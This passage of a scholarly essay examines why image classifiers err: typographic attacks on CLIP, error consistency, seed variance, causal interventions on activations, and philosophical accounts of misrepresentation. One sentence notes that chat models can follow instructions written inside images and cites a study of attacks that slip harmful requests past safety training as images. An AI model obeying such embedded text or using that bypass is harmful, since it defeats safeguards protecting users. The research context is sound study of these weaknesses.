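The researchers were therefore able to use the neurons to find new errors, including some where the text was not the name of the class. Someone who knew the training data might have guessed that "trash" would cause an error, since the word often appears on bins. But they could not have learned from the data alone where in the network the written word takes effect, or whether blocking it there would correct the error.

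In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) studied versions of CLIP built as vision transformers. These networks summarize the whole picture in one position, and components called attention heads copy information into it from different patches of the picture. The researchers found that a few heads in the second half of the network drew mostly on patches that contained text. They removed these heads' contributions to the summary, starting with the most text-focused, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a full percentage point.

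In the smallest of the five models, this meant disabling 6 of 144 heads. Accuracy on photographs with a wrong class name printed on them rose from 46.9% to 66.5%, compared with 75.3% on photographs without added text. Across the five models, accuracy on three sets of ordinary pictures fell by at most about one point. Hufe and colleagues also adjusted how much the selected heads drew on the picture, and found that the printed label became more probable as they drew on it more. The training data may explain why CLIP learned to read, but these interventions show which parts carry the word to the output, which comparing pictures could not show.

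The piggy-bank neuron is probably not an example of interference from superposition, because money and dollar signs are related and often appear together. Other CLIP neurons combine subjects with no such link. One responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, which have similar spellings. Goh and colleagues list superposition as a possible reason for such combinations, along with coincidence and confusion between the words early in training.

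Newer models still make the text-label error. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by an average of 26%. Chat models that use larger language models are harder to mislead, even with the same kind of image network. Researchers are still working on the internal remedy. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) intervenes on selected heads in five CLIP models and tests chat models that accept images, and *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses more natural-looking text, such as neon signs, billboards and watermarks. As well as mislabeling images, chat models can follow text in a picture as an instruction. *QuISE* (2026) describes such attacks, including one that gets harmful requests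 past safety training by presenting them as images.

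## Testing whether the inside of the network adds anything

A picture's resemblance to the training set is the same for every network trained on that set. If two such networks label the picture differently, a resemblance score can support at most one of the labels, so it cannot fully explain both answers. Comparing the two networks is a control, since the inputs are the same and only the network differs.

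Suppose two networks disagree on 10% of test pictures. Any rule that predicts one label per picture from the inputs alone must be wrong about at least one of the networks on each of those pictures. Averaged over both networks, it can match at most 95% of their labels, whatever similarity measure it uses.

A defender of the similarity explanation can reply that the two networks respond to the same resemblances but weight them differently. This could work as it did in the exemplar model, where changing the weights changed the tall bowl's label from "cup" to "bowl" with the same four stored items. Someone who sees only a classifier's answers can estimate its weights from a few test items and use them to predict its answers to new ones. For an item 4 wide and 3 high, equal weights predict "bowl" at 0.57, while a weight of 0.9 on width predicts "cup" at 0.91. These predictions could be wrong,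 so the reply does not depend on choosing weights to fit answers that are already known.

Researchers infer the weighting of cues in real networks in much the same way. They used cue-conflict images to calculate a shape percentage for each network, and HANS sentences to measure how much BERT relied on word overlap. The weighting is a property of the network, so the control argument does show that inputs alone are not enough. But researchers can find the weighting without measuring anything inside the network. To show that internal states add something, they need a question that behavioural evidence does not answer.

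### Measuring shared errors

Two classifiers with the same accuracy may fail on the same pictures or on entirely different ones. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of this called error consistency. For each picture, the researcher notes only whether each classifier was right or wrong. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the share of pictures on which both were right or both were wrong. If the classifiers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are independent, the expected agreement is

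c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

With accuracies of 90% and 80%, the expected agreement is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If the classifiers actually agree on 85% of pictures, kappa is 0.11/0.26, or about 0.42. Kappa is 0 when the classifiers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 when they fail on exactly the same pictures.

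In this example kappa could not have exceeded 0.16/0.26, or 0.62, because classifiers whose accuracies differ by 10 points must disagree on at least 10% of pictures. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, warn about this limit and recommend comparing classifiers of similar accuracy. When the accuracies are equal, kappa is the probability that the second classifier copies the first one's answer, if it answers independently the rest of the time.

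Kappa is also a noisy measure. In simulations by Klein and colleagues, the 95% confidence interval was still about 0.2 wide with 400 pictures, and they recommend at least 1,000. They also reanalysed an earlier comparison of 52 networks with people. People were still clearly more consistent with one another than the networks were with people, but the confidence intervals of networks next to each other in the ranking overlapped.

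Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The networks, whatever their architecture, were more consistent with one another than people were. Their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict images. Shared training photographs could explain why the networks fail together, as the similarity account would predict, but so could their similar designs.

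Newer models do somewhat better. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 58 vision models and 19 people on photographs with unusual distortions, such as mosaics made from other pictures. It reports kappas between models and people of 0.15 to 0.45 in a figure caption, but 0 to 0.4 in the main text. One of the best models classified 67.5% of the pictures correctly, compared with 47.0% for the average person. If kappa were calculated over all the pictures together, that difference alone would limit it to about 0.60. Only one person judged each picture, so the experiment cannot show how consistent people are with one another.

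*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) reports how consistent people were with one another on 80 silhouettes, which ten people had labelled in an earlier experiment. Of the 45 models tested, 34 were more accurate than people, but 30 of those 34 were less consistent with people than people were with one another. The other four, led by Claude Opus 4.6, reached the human level. The uncertainty is large because there were only 80 pictures.

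Kappa ignores which wrong label each classifier chose. If one network calls the swimming alligator a cliff and another calls it a lynx, that counts as agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines kappa with an existing measure called misclassification agreement, which records how often two classifiers give the same label when both are wrong. One measure can be high when the other is low. When contrast was very low, people largely agreed on which pictures were hard but much less on the wrong answer. Under another distortion, they made mistakes on different pictures, but when they got the same picture wrong, they tended to choose the same label. A similarity measure that identifies hard pictures may therefore be useless for predicting how a network will label them.

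Xu and colleagues also use these patterns to infer which cues a network relies on. If a distortion impairs a network's performance more than people's, they conclude that the network depends more on whatever the distortion disrupts. This inference applies the defender's reply and requires only outputs.

Two classifiers could have a kappa of 1 and still work in different ways. Geirhos and colleagues compare them to quicksort and mergesort, two sorting procedures that take different steps but always produce the same list. Similarly, only an internal measurement could distinguish between the looped network and the simple chain built by He, Wu and colleagues.

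### Networks that differ only by chance

The control argument is cleanest when the networks have the same architecture, training set and settings, and differ only in their random seed. The seed is a number that determines a network's starting weights and the order of its training pictures.

Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, trained pairs of such networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and photographs of house numbers. Two networks that each get 10% of pictures wrong could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. The measured disagreement rate was close to the error rate. For networks trained on the same data, the error rate was typically between 1 and 1.3 times the disagreement rate.

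This limits how many errors the networks can share. If each is wrong on 10% of pictures, together they make 20 errors per 100 pictures. Every disagreement involves at least one error, so 10 disagreements leave at most 10 errors, or 5 pictures on which both networks give the same wrong label. At most half of each network's errors are therefore shared. If the error rate is 1.3 times the disagreement rate, the limit rises to about 62%.

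The result also held when the two networks started from the same weights and saw the same pictures in a different order. Changing the order changed which pictures the networks got wrong, even though it doesn't affect an exemplar model's similarity totals or any other score calculated from the training set as a whole.

Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, repeated training more times, on five kinds of medical image. For each combination of image type and architecture, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. They called an image unstable if the 50 networks did not all give it the same diagnosis. The share of unstable images ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. The 50% figure is less severe than it sounds, because one differing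 diagnosis out of 50 is enough to make an image unstable. Still, nearly all the networks had statistically indistinguishable accuracies, so a hospital would have had no good reason to prefer one network's diagnoses to another's.

All 50 networks gave some images the same wrong diagnosis, which could be due to the images themselves or to the layers the networks share. These images seem the best candidates for an explanation based on inputs, since the error does not depend on the seed. However, all 50 networks started as copies of one network pretrained on ImageNet, differing only in their last layer. A weakness in the inherited layers could produce the same error every time, even if the image did not resemble the wrong class.

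Networks trained with different seeds differ mostly in which pictures they get wrong. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) draws on 240,000 sets of predictions for the CIFAR-10 test pictures. A fully trained network's error rate on one part of the test set was almost unrelated to its error rate on another. A seed that does well on one set of pictures therefore probably does so by chance rather than because it is better in general.

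The choice of seed can matter much more under attack. Certified robustness is the share of inputs for which a program can prove that no perturbation up to a given size changes the label. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), this share varied by up to 83 percentage points across ten seeds. In an earlier experiment cited in the paper, the ordinary accuracy of ResNet-50 varied by only half a point across 50 seeds. The large variation in certified robustness fits the finding that some adversarial examples depend on quirks of a single network, but the gap may also partly reflect how hard each network is for the program to analyse.

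Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021), in *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, extended the comparison to networks that differed more from each other. They paired a ResNet-50 with other networks, nearly all of them between 74% and 78% accurate on ImageNet, and counted the pictures that only one network in each pair got right. The count was lowest for retrained copies of ResNet-50 and rose for networks with other settings, then other architectures, then other training objectives, and was highest for networks trained on other data.

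Only the last of these steps necessarily changes which training pictures a test picture can resemble. The differences in data still had a visible effect, as a version of CLIP was better at recognising human-made things and ResNet-50 was better at animals and other natural things. Training data and the details of the network therefore both affect which errors occur, and a full explanation of a particular error may need both.

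### Images that split two networks

Ordinary test pictures reveal disagreements only by chance. A controversial stimulus is an image that someone has built so that two models confidently give it different labels. Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 of them for four classifiers, all adversarially trained on ImageNet. They worked as follows:

1. They chose two of the four classifiers and gave each a different target label, such as "lion" for one and "race car" for the other. The labels came from a list of eight.
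2. They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of numbers, to produce candidate images.
3. A search adjusted the numbers to raise both classifiers' probabilities for their own targets. It used only the classifiers' outputs.
4. They kept the three images that best split the classifiers for every combination of classifiers and labels.
5. Ten people judged each image by choosing between the two labels. Sixty people took part altogether.

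Each classifier matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images built around it. A person's choice matched the majority choice of the other people who saw the same image 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on images that all ten people had labelled the same way.

The four classifiers' scores had to average 50%, because a person who agreed with one of the two classifiers always disagreed with the other. One classifier could still have stood out. If it had matched people 86% of the time, the other three would have averaged about 38%. The informative result is that no classifier stood out, even though people clearly saw one label or the other in most of the images.

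The classifiers matched people more often, 64.6% to 72.0% of the time, on images built to make two of the others disagree. Seventeen other robust classifiers, not used to make the images, matched individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while pairs of people matched each other 81.3% of the time. Part of each classifier's disagreement with people was therefore specific to that classifier, and part was common to robust classifiers in general.

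These images are an extreme case for the control argument. All four classifiers had trained on ImageNet, so comparing an image with those photographs gives the same result for both classifiers in a pair. Yet in a sample of the images, the classifiers gave their own target labels an average probability of 0.99, counting only the two competing labels. Visible resemblance doesn't explain the disagreement either, since it favored each classifier's label about half the time.

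The experiment cannot identify which difference between the classifiers was responsible. Two were convolutional networks and two were transformers, and ResNet-101 was trained on a shorter schedule and with weaker random alterations of its training pictures than the other three. Reznik and colleagues had only one trained copy of each classifier, so they could not separate these effects from the effect of the seed. They also measured nothing inside the classifiers. Their results show that the networks differ in ways that comparing inputs cannot capture, but those differences might still lie in how the networks weight cues.

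### Predicting which answers are wrong

If internal measurements add something, they should help identify a network's errors on new pictures. A test of this has to compare them with predictors that need less access to the network.

| Predictor | What it uses | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to another class | The picture and the labelled data | Inputs alone |
| Maximum softmax probability | The network's confidence | Behavioural |
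| Assessor model | Inputs or outputs, with a record of past successes and failures | Behavioural |
| Disagreement after retraining | The labels from several networks | Behavioural |
| Probe | Activations, with a record of past successes and failures | Internal |
| Neighbour distance in a hidden layer | Activations for the new picture and the training pictures | Internal |

An assessor model is a second model that learns to predict how the first will perform. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict some property from a network's activations, here whether the network's answer is correct.

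Inputs alone can predict errors quite well when the true boundary between classes is known. The figures from Kindermans and Staats's curve task imply that the network misclassified about 11% of the pictures very close to that boundary and about 0.6% of the rest. Pictures near the boundary were therefore riskier, although the network still classified most of them correctly. Distance from the boundary can't be calculated exactly for photographs, because nobody has a formula for the boundary.

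The standard output-based predictor of errors is the maximum softmax probability, which is the network's confidence. It requires no extra computation and works well enough to be a serious baseline. But it is least useful for confident errors, because it cannot separate right answers from wrong ones among predictions with the same confidence. A predictor based on the network's internal states must make that distinction to add anything.

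In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained a set of decision trees to detect likely errors from a network's full list of output probabilities. They tested the trees on a ResNet-50 that identified 37 breeds of cats and dogs, and on two medical tasks. Of the predictions that the trees flagged as errors, 62% were wrong for the pets and 66% for photographs of skin lesions. The networks' overall error rates on these tasks were about 23% and 21%, so flagged predictions were roughly three times as likely to be wrong as predictions overall.

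This precision was higher than that of a rule based on maximum softmax probability, but that rule was a weak baseline. It flagged every prediction with below-average confidence, including many correct ones. A stricter cut-off would probably have raised its precision, so the comparison does not show that the whole list contains more useful information than its largest number.

A second set of trees used the same probabilities to predict whether an error was serious, such as calling a malignant lesion benign. When the trees predicted a serious error, the system switched to the most probable label in the other group. This reduced serious errors by 34.1% for skin lesions, 12.6% for prostate tissue and 7.7% for the pets. The outputs alone therefore contain some information about whether an error is serious, as well as whether there is one.

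Results for activations are mixed. Distance in the last hidden layer added information beyond confidence for most of the networks that Xiong and colleagues examined, but a related distance did not help *ShiftGuard* detect errors. Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour vote outperformed the network on adversarial images, but that advantage may not carry over to ordinary errors.

A fair test needs pictures that were not used to build the predictor, especially when the predictor is a probe. A linear probe on ResNet18's 512 final activations can usually separate any 500 pictures into two groups perfectly, even if the groups are random, so a perfect score on the pictures used to build it is not evidence that it can predict errors. The best comparison is with an assessor that is given the network's full output and the same record of past errors, because the probe then has to find something that the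 output does not contain.

Even a probe that passed this test would not show that the network used the information the probe reads to produce its answer. The network calculates its activations from the picture, so they contain no information about the picture that is missing from the pixels. In principle, an assessor trained only on pixels could learn to predict the same errors if it had enough examples. The probe's success would show that the information is easier to read from the activations, which is useful to an engineer with limited data.

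#### What people learn from a network's neighbours

In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked 149 people to predict whether a classifier would label pictures as related to baseball. Everyone saw three blocks of 20 pictures and learned the classifier's answer after each picture. In the last two blocks, one group also saw the four pictures closest to each test picture on a map built from the network's activations.

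In the final block, people who saw the neighbours correctly predicted 14.3 of the classifier's 20 answers on average, compared with 12.8 for the others. The neighbours clearly helped, but the classifier was right on 14 of the 20 pictures in every block, so someone who recognised baseball and always predicted that the classifier would be right would have scored 14 without any help. The group that saw no neighbours scored below 14 because they expected errors in the wrong places.

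Seeing the neighbours also made people worse at judging for themselves whether a picture was about baseball. Their accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two, while people who weren't shown neighbours stayed at about 98%. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that the way people saw the pictures had moved closer to how the classifier sorted them. The researchers had chosen test pictures whose neighbours often belonged to the other class, so people may also have trusted misleading examples.

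No group saw neighbours chosen by pixel distance or by another network. The experiment therefore shows that similar pictures help people predict this classifier, but it cannot show that the similarity had to be measured using the classifier's own internal states.

### What changing an activation can show

An activation can predict an error without helping to cause it. Suppose a simple network chooses between "apple" and "iPod". One hidden unit, t, responds to the written word "iPod" and adds three times its activation to the iPod logit. Another unit, u, responds to the same word but has no connection to either logit. The apple logit is 2. For an apple with a note reading "iPod" on it, both units have an activation of 1, so the iPod logit is 3 and the network outputs "iPod" with a confidence of 0.73.

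A probe could predict this error equally well from t or from u. An experimenter can tell them apart by changing each in turn:

| Change | iPod logit | Apple logit | Answer and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2 | iPod, 0.73 |
| Set u to 0 | 3 | 2 | iPod, 0.73 |
| Set t to 0 | 0 | 2 | Apple, 0.88 |

All three rows use the same picture, so its resemblance to every training picture is also the same. Only the activation differs. This is a stricter control than comparing two trained networks, which may differ in millions of weights. If the label changes, the activation affected it, which no improvement in prediction could establish.

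Someone can also intervene from outside the network by removing the note, and the network would then answer "apple". This is good evidence that the note caused the error, and it requires no access to the network's internals. But removing the note changes every activation that responds to it, including u, so this test cannot show which of those activations mattered. Hufe and colleagues intervened inside a real network, CLIP, by disabling some of its heads. Accuracy rose even though the printed words stayed in the pictures.

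Setting an activation to zero in such an experiment may create a state that no real picture produces, and the network's response may then reveal little about how it normally works. It is safer to leave the note in the picture and give t the value it has for the same apple without the note. If the answer returns to "apple", the difference in t was enough to cause the error. The experimenter should also change other units by a similar amount, to check whether any disturbance of that size would change the answer.

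A change that leaves the answer the same is harder to interpret. If a third unit also carried the word to the iPod logit with a weight of 3, that logit would start at 6. Setting t to 0 would lower it to 3, which is still more than 2, so the answer would remain "iPod". The experimenter might wrongly conclude that t played no part. Changing several units together can reveal such backups, but the number of combinations grows very quickly with the number of units.

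The same reasoning applies to larger properties of a network, such as the superposition that Stevinson and colleagues varied in small networks.

Changing t also cannot explain why training gave t so much influence over the iPod logit. To test whether captions that repeat the words in a picture are responsible, a researcher would have to retrain the network without pictures that have such captions. Networks trained on identical data already make different errors, so the researcher would need to train several networks with those pictures and several without them, using different random seeds.

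## Whether an error is a misrepresentation

The small example network classified an apple as an iPod. Setting the unit t to 0 restored the right answer, so t's activation helped cause the error. Whether t also misrepresented the apple as an iPod depends on what t represents. It responds to the written word "iPod", and the apple had a note with that word on it. If t represents the word, then its activation was accurate, and the mistake came later, when the network treated the word as evidence about the object.

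### Three claims about one state

Someone who blames an internal state for an error may mean any of the following:

- The state caused the error, so changing the state would have changed the output.
- The state carried information about the input, so an observer who knew the state could guess some property of the input better than one who did not.
- The state represented the input wrongly. It was about some property, and the input did not have that property.

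Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others. Unit u carried information about the note but had no effect on the answer. Random noise added to a layer can cause an error without carrying any information about the picture. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Use and usability* that a stroke might change how a frog catches prey, but not because the damage has any content about prey.

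*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes a similar distinction between properties that a probe can read from a network's activations and properties that later layers use. Neither is enough for misrepresentation. There must also be a fact about what the network's internal state represents, and that fact must allow the state to be wrong.

### The horse and the cow at night

Someone sees a cow at night and takes it for a horse. The cow has triggered the same internal state that horses trigger. If the state means "horse", it is mistaken. But if a state means whatever reliably triggers it, this one means "horse or cow at night", which is true of the animal. On this view, any apparent error can be added to what the state means, so the state can never misrepresent anything. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

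Measuring information more carefully makes the problem worse. The usual measure is mutual information, which Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defines as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains when Y is known. Suppose a person sees 40 horses, 50 cows by day and 10 cows at night, and the state is active only for the horses and the cows at night. The uncertainty about whether an animal is a horse is 0.97 bits. Knowing the state reduces it to 0.36 bits on average, so the state carries 0.61 bits about "horse". But it carries a full bit about "horse or cow at night", because it is active for exactly those animals. A researcher who chose the meaning about which the state carries the most information would therefore choose "horse or cow at night", and the state would always be right.

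The philosopher Fred Dretske, who tried to explain representation in terms of information, used a stricter notion of information. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for Dretske, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. If the animal in view is a cow, for example, a state cannot carry the information that it is a horse. Since information in this sense is never false, a false representation must get its content from something else.

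### A standard from function

Dretske and Ruth Millikan looked for the missing standard in biological function. A heart that has stopped is still supposed to pump blood. On Millikan's account, this is because pumping blood helped ancestral creatures survive, which explains why hearts exist today. Hearts also make a thumping noise, but the noise does not explain why they exist, so it is not their function. Similarly, if a state has the function of indicating horses, it malfunctions when a cow sets it off. The state still means "horse", because its meaning depends on its function, not on everything that triggers it.

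*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between the AI researcher John Wentworth and the philosopher Steve Petersen, extends this account to neural networks, with training in place of natural selection. If training has optimised a pattern of activations to occur exactly when a picture contains a horse, the pattern represents horses, even if cows sometimes produce it because the optimisation was imperfect. To find out what a state represents, a researcher would then have to study what training rewarded as well as what the finished network does. Wentworth does not endorse the account, but thinks it at least addresses misrepresentation, which purely correlational methods do not.

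A reader of the dialogue objects that selection may never have favoured one of the two meanings over the other. If none of a person's ancestors saw a cow at night, nothing selected against responding to one. The same problem arises in training. ImageNet's photographs of elephants show elephants with elephant skin, so training rewards a state that responds to the skin about as much as one that responds to the animal. If the state's function is to indicate the skin, it was correct about the cat with elephant skin. Adversarial training would reduce the problem for perturbed pictures, because it penalises the wrong response to them.

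Selection also acts on whole networks. Other readers point out that a network could recognise horses perfectly even if each unit responded to a mixture, such as horses, cows at night and submarines, as long as the units together gave the right answer. Training would then have given the network the function of recognising horses without giving any single unit the function of indicating them.

### Whose standard is it?

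Petersen also argues that when people say a classifier has misrepresented a raccoon by labeling it "cat", they are relying on their own standard, that "cat" should apply only to cats. Petersen compares the label to a false sentence in Wikipedia, which is false only because of what readers take it to mean. The philosophers, however, were looking for states that are wrong by the system's own standard. A language model that writes "the earth is flat" may be doing well by its own standard, if those words were likely to come next.

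The neuroscientist Poldrack thinks that networks avoid the problem (*The physics of representation*, 2020). When a network called a perturbed image of a panda a gibbon, the disjunctive meaning of its response would be "gibbon, or adversarial example that produces this response". But researchers know exactly that they trained the network to minimise errors in classifying pictures of objects. Poldrack argues that the response is clearly an error relative to that objective.

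The labels set the standard for whether an output is wrong. When Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on slightly altered images of dogs labelled "cat", the training objective counted "cat" as the correct answer for those images and "dog" as an error. CLIP is a harder case, because its training captions may well have rewarded linking the written word "iPod" with iPods. Classifying an apple with a label reading "iPod" as an iPod is a clear error only in the classification task CLIP was given after training.

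Whether the standard for calling an error a misrepresentation can come from outside the network depends on the purpose of the inquiry. An engineer who wants to know why a network mislabels stop signs can use the road authorities' definition of a stop sign, but someone who wants to show that a network has contents of its own, without anyone interpreting it, can't rely on an outside standard. For adversarial examples, even the outside standard is disputed, since Buckner doubts that there is usually a fact about what they depict.

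Another reader of the dialogue proposes to do without functions and count a "horse" state as mistaken when it leads to bad predictions. If the person at the window thinks a torch is equally likely to reveal brown fur or black-and-white patches, "horse or cow at night" describes the state accurately. If the person confidently expects a horse and the torch shows a cow, the state was wrong, whatever evolution selected it for. The reader also wants perceptions to be right or wrong about things that have never mattered for survival, such as whether a light in the sky is a star or a comet.

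The proposal suits a system that makes many predictions from one state. An ordinary image classifier makes only one, the list of probabilities for its labels, and checking that list requires the labels again. But the proposal gives confidence a role that the function account leaves out. If a network gave "horse" and "cow" a probability of 0.5 each for animals like this, its output would indicate an ambiguity, whereas a probability of 0.99 for "horse" would be a prediction that usually fails.

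### A frog and a pellet

Philosophers also disagree about what a claim of misrepresentation would explain. Suppose a frog snaps at a dark pellet that rolls past and looks like a fly. Baker and colleagues note that biologists have known for decades which part of the frog's brain responds to small moving dark spots and controls the snap. They still debate whether its activity means "food" or "small moving object". If it means "small moving object", the activity was correct and the frog was unlucky, but if it means "food", the activity misrepresented the pellet.

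William Ramsey asks what a state does as a representation that it would not do as a mere cause. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, reports that Ramsey calls this role the state's "job description". When a frog snaps at a pellet, the pellet's image crosses its eye, cells in its brain fire and its tongue shoots out. This causal chain explains the snap without mentioning food. Yetman quotes Ramsey's complaint that researchers now apply the word "representation" to anything "causally relevant to the processing".

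The case for calling an internal state a representation would be stronger if the state could stand in for something absent, as the frog's would if it kept track of a fly behind a leaf. Many image classifiers simply process a picture layer by layer to produce a label, so their states look more like the frog's trigger than like a map. By Ramsey's test, anyone who says that such a network represented a panda as a gibbon must explain what this adds to a description of its activations and weights.

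In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea argues that describing a state as a representation adds an explanation of failure. Snapping at small moving things feeds frogs because those things are usually food, and natural selection has kept the behaviour for that reason. When a frog snaps at a pellet, the snap fails because a state that normally occurs with food has occurred without it. The chain of causes is the same for a fly and a pellet, so it does not by itself explain why one snap succeeds and the other fails. A classifier that has learned to recognise gibbons can be treated in the same way, with training in place of natural selection.

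Shea thinks behaviour alone cannot reveal a representation. A frog whose brain has been destroyed can still wipe irritants off many parts of its skin. It may do so through direct reflexes or by computing with internal states that track where the irritant is, and we can only find out which by investigating the mechanism. Shea also holds that representations can exist even where mentioning them explains little. Similarly, natural selection still operates on dark moths in a dark forest when predation is enough to explain their numbers.

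Yetman objects that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. A map of Toronto that shows only the highways correctly will serve a driver who stays on them. Someone with an accurate map will reliably go the wrong way if they hold the compass backwards. In a pond full of flies, the frog could benefit from a state that represents every small moving object as food. An explanation of a failure therefore has to include how and in what circumstances the system uses the state.

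Egan takes a more deflationary view in *Explaining Representation*, a reply to the philosopher Mohan Matthen. Egan says that the theory proper specifies the mathematical function a system computes and how it does so. Content is an "explanatory gloss" that connects the theory to the question people started with. It depends on the environment, but also on the task and on what is useful to the person explaining. For the frog, the theory would describe how the brain turns patterns of light into a signal to snap. "Food" is the gloss because people wanted to know how frogs feed. In a tank where pellets were the only food, the same mechanism could get the gloss "pellet", and snapping at one would count as a success.

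If Egan is right, no further experiment could show whether the network "really" misrepresented the panda. The weights and activations give the mathematical account, and "it represented a panda as a gibbon" relates that account to the job of naming animals. This gloss still helps people follow what happens to information inside the system. Richmond similarly treats talk of representation as using a familiar structure to model an unfamiliar one. Engineers describe a circuit in 1s and 0s without first having to define what makes a voltage a representation.

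Poldrack argues that a network that recognises photographs it has never seen must have internal states that reflect the structure of the visible world. A system that memorised the right response to each input would need an entry for every possible input. One greyscale pixel has 256 possible values, and two have 65,536 combinations. Poldrack's example, a photograph with about 1.5 million pixels, is one of 256 to the power of 1.5 million possible images. A network with tens of millions of adjustable numbers cannot store an entry for each. The frog could not rely on memorised responses either, because it will never receive exactly the same pattern of light from two flies.

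This rules out a table of exact matches, but not a rule that compares new inputs with stored ones, as the exemplar model does. Yetman considers a translation rule of this kind that indexes words by their pairs of letters. "Kitty" is not among the stored words, but it shares more pairs with "kitten" than with "cat", so the rule outputs the French word for "kitten". Yetman argues that the stored letter patterns already count as representations, so retrieval by similarity is one way representations can work, not an alternative to them. On that view, an input-similarity explanation and a representational one could both be true of the same error.

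The argument from numbers does not establish what the structured internal states are about. The frog can avoid memorising every pattern of light with a state for "small moving object" just as well as with one for "food". The argument therefore leaves open whether the frog misrepresented the pellet.

### Harding's tests

The philosopher Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the question into experiments. Harding assumes that a researcher has fixed a task and a way of scoring outputs, and proposes three criteria for saying that activations represent a property:

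1. Information: the activations carry information about the property. The test is whether a probe trained on some inputs can read the property from the activations for new ones.
2. Use: the system uses that information for the task. The researcher changes the activations so that probes become less certain about the property, while their readings of other properties stay nearly the same. The output should get worse in the expected way.
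3. Misrepresentation: the activations can be wrong about the property. For an input that the system got wrong, the researcher moves the probes' reading towards the true value, again leaving other properties alone. If the output improves in the expected way, the activations had misrepresented the property.

It matters that the output changes in the expected way. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time. Removing information about whether the subject is singular should make the model split its probability between "is" and "are". If it switched to "was" instead, the removal must have disturbed something else.

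Harding illustrates misrepresentation with the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room", which an imagined version of BERT classifies as ungrammatical. One hypothesis is that the network represented "waltzes" as a verb. A researcher could test this by changing the activations until the probes classified "waltzes" as a noun, and checking whether BERT gave "grammatical" a higher probability. If it did not, the hypothesis about those activations would fail.

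The tests show why the earlier intervention in the apple case was not enough. Pictures of iPods often include the word, so a probe might read "an iPod is present" from t. That reading is false for the apple, and setting t to 0 corrects it and improves the answer, which looks like misrepresentation. But a second probe might read "the word 'iPod' is present" from t, and that reading was true until the experimenter set t to 0. The change altered both properties, so it fails the condition that an intervention leave other properties alone. The disjunction problem therefore returns when researchers cannot change one property without changing the other, and Harding accepts that it may then be indeterminate which one the activations represent.

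Harding's standard of correctness depends on the chosen task, as Harding acknowledges. The aim is to test explanations of a network's performance, and such tests do not require the network to have meanings independent of people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt the three criteria. Others drop the misrepresentation criterion. Yetman thinks it ties representation too closely to success, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) calls it redundant for its own account of belief.

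### How far the error studies reach

Baker and colleagues sort uses of the word "representation" into three levels. They do not rank them, because each suits different research.

| Level | What makes a state a representation | What makes it a misrepresentation |
|---|---|---|
| 1: information | It carries information about something | Nothing at this level |
| 2: usable information | The information is relevant to a task or in a format that the system could use | It fails the assumed task, or a limited decoder gets it wrong |
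| 3: used information | It affects what the system does | It produces behaviour that would have suited a different situation |

Because of the disjunction problem, no response counts as an error at Level 1. If a brain area responds to faces and also to electric sockets that look like faces, it carries information about "faces or sockets". A Level 2 description adds the assumption that the area's task is to find people, which makes its response to a socket a mistake.

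Studies that record only a network's labels don't measure internal states, but they can still bear on Level 3. Baker and colleagues give the example of frogs that catch cardboard cut-outs sharing only a worm's rough shape and movement, which suggests that the frogs use only those features. Cue-conflict images and the HANS sentences support the same kind of inference about networks, but don't show which internal states are involved. Baker and colleagues add that unnatural stimuli may trigger different mechanisms from natural ones, a concern that also applies to images of cats with elephant skin.

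A VGG-16 neuron responded both to birds' heads and to images of other things altered to get the label "bird". This is a Level 1 finding, but it becomes a Level 2 misrepresentation if one assumes that the neuron's function is to help detect birds. Papernot and McDaniel's neighbour counts also belong at Level 2, because they show that a simple vote could use the information in each layer, but not whether the network used it.

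Hufe and colleagues reached Level 3 when they disabled heads in CLIP and accuracy rose. Their experiment shows that the network used the information the heads carried, but not that this information was wrong, since the printed words were in the pictures. "Misuse", a term from Baker and colleagues, describes this better. Their example is a person wearing glasses that shift the view to one side. The visual system still has good information about where an object is, but the person's hand goes to the wrong place.

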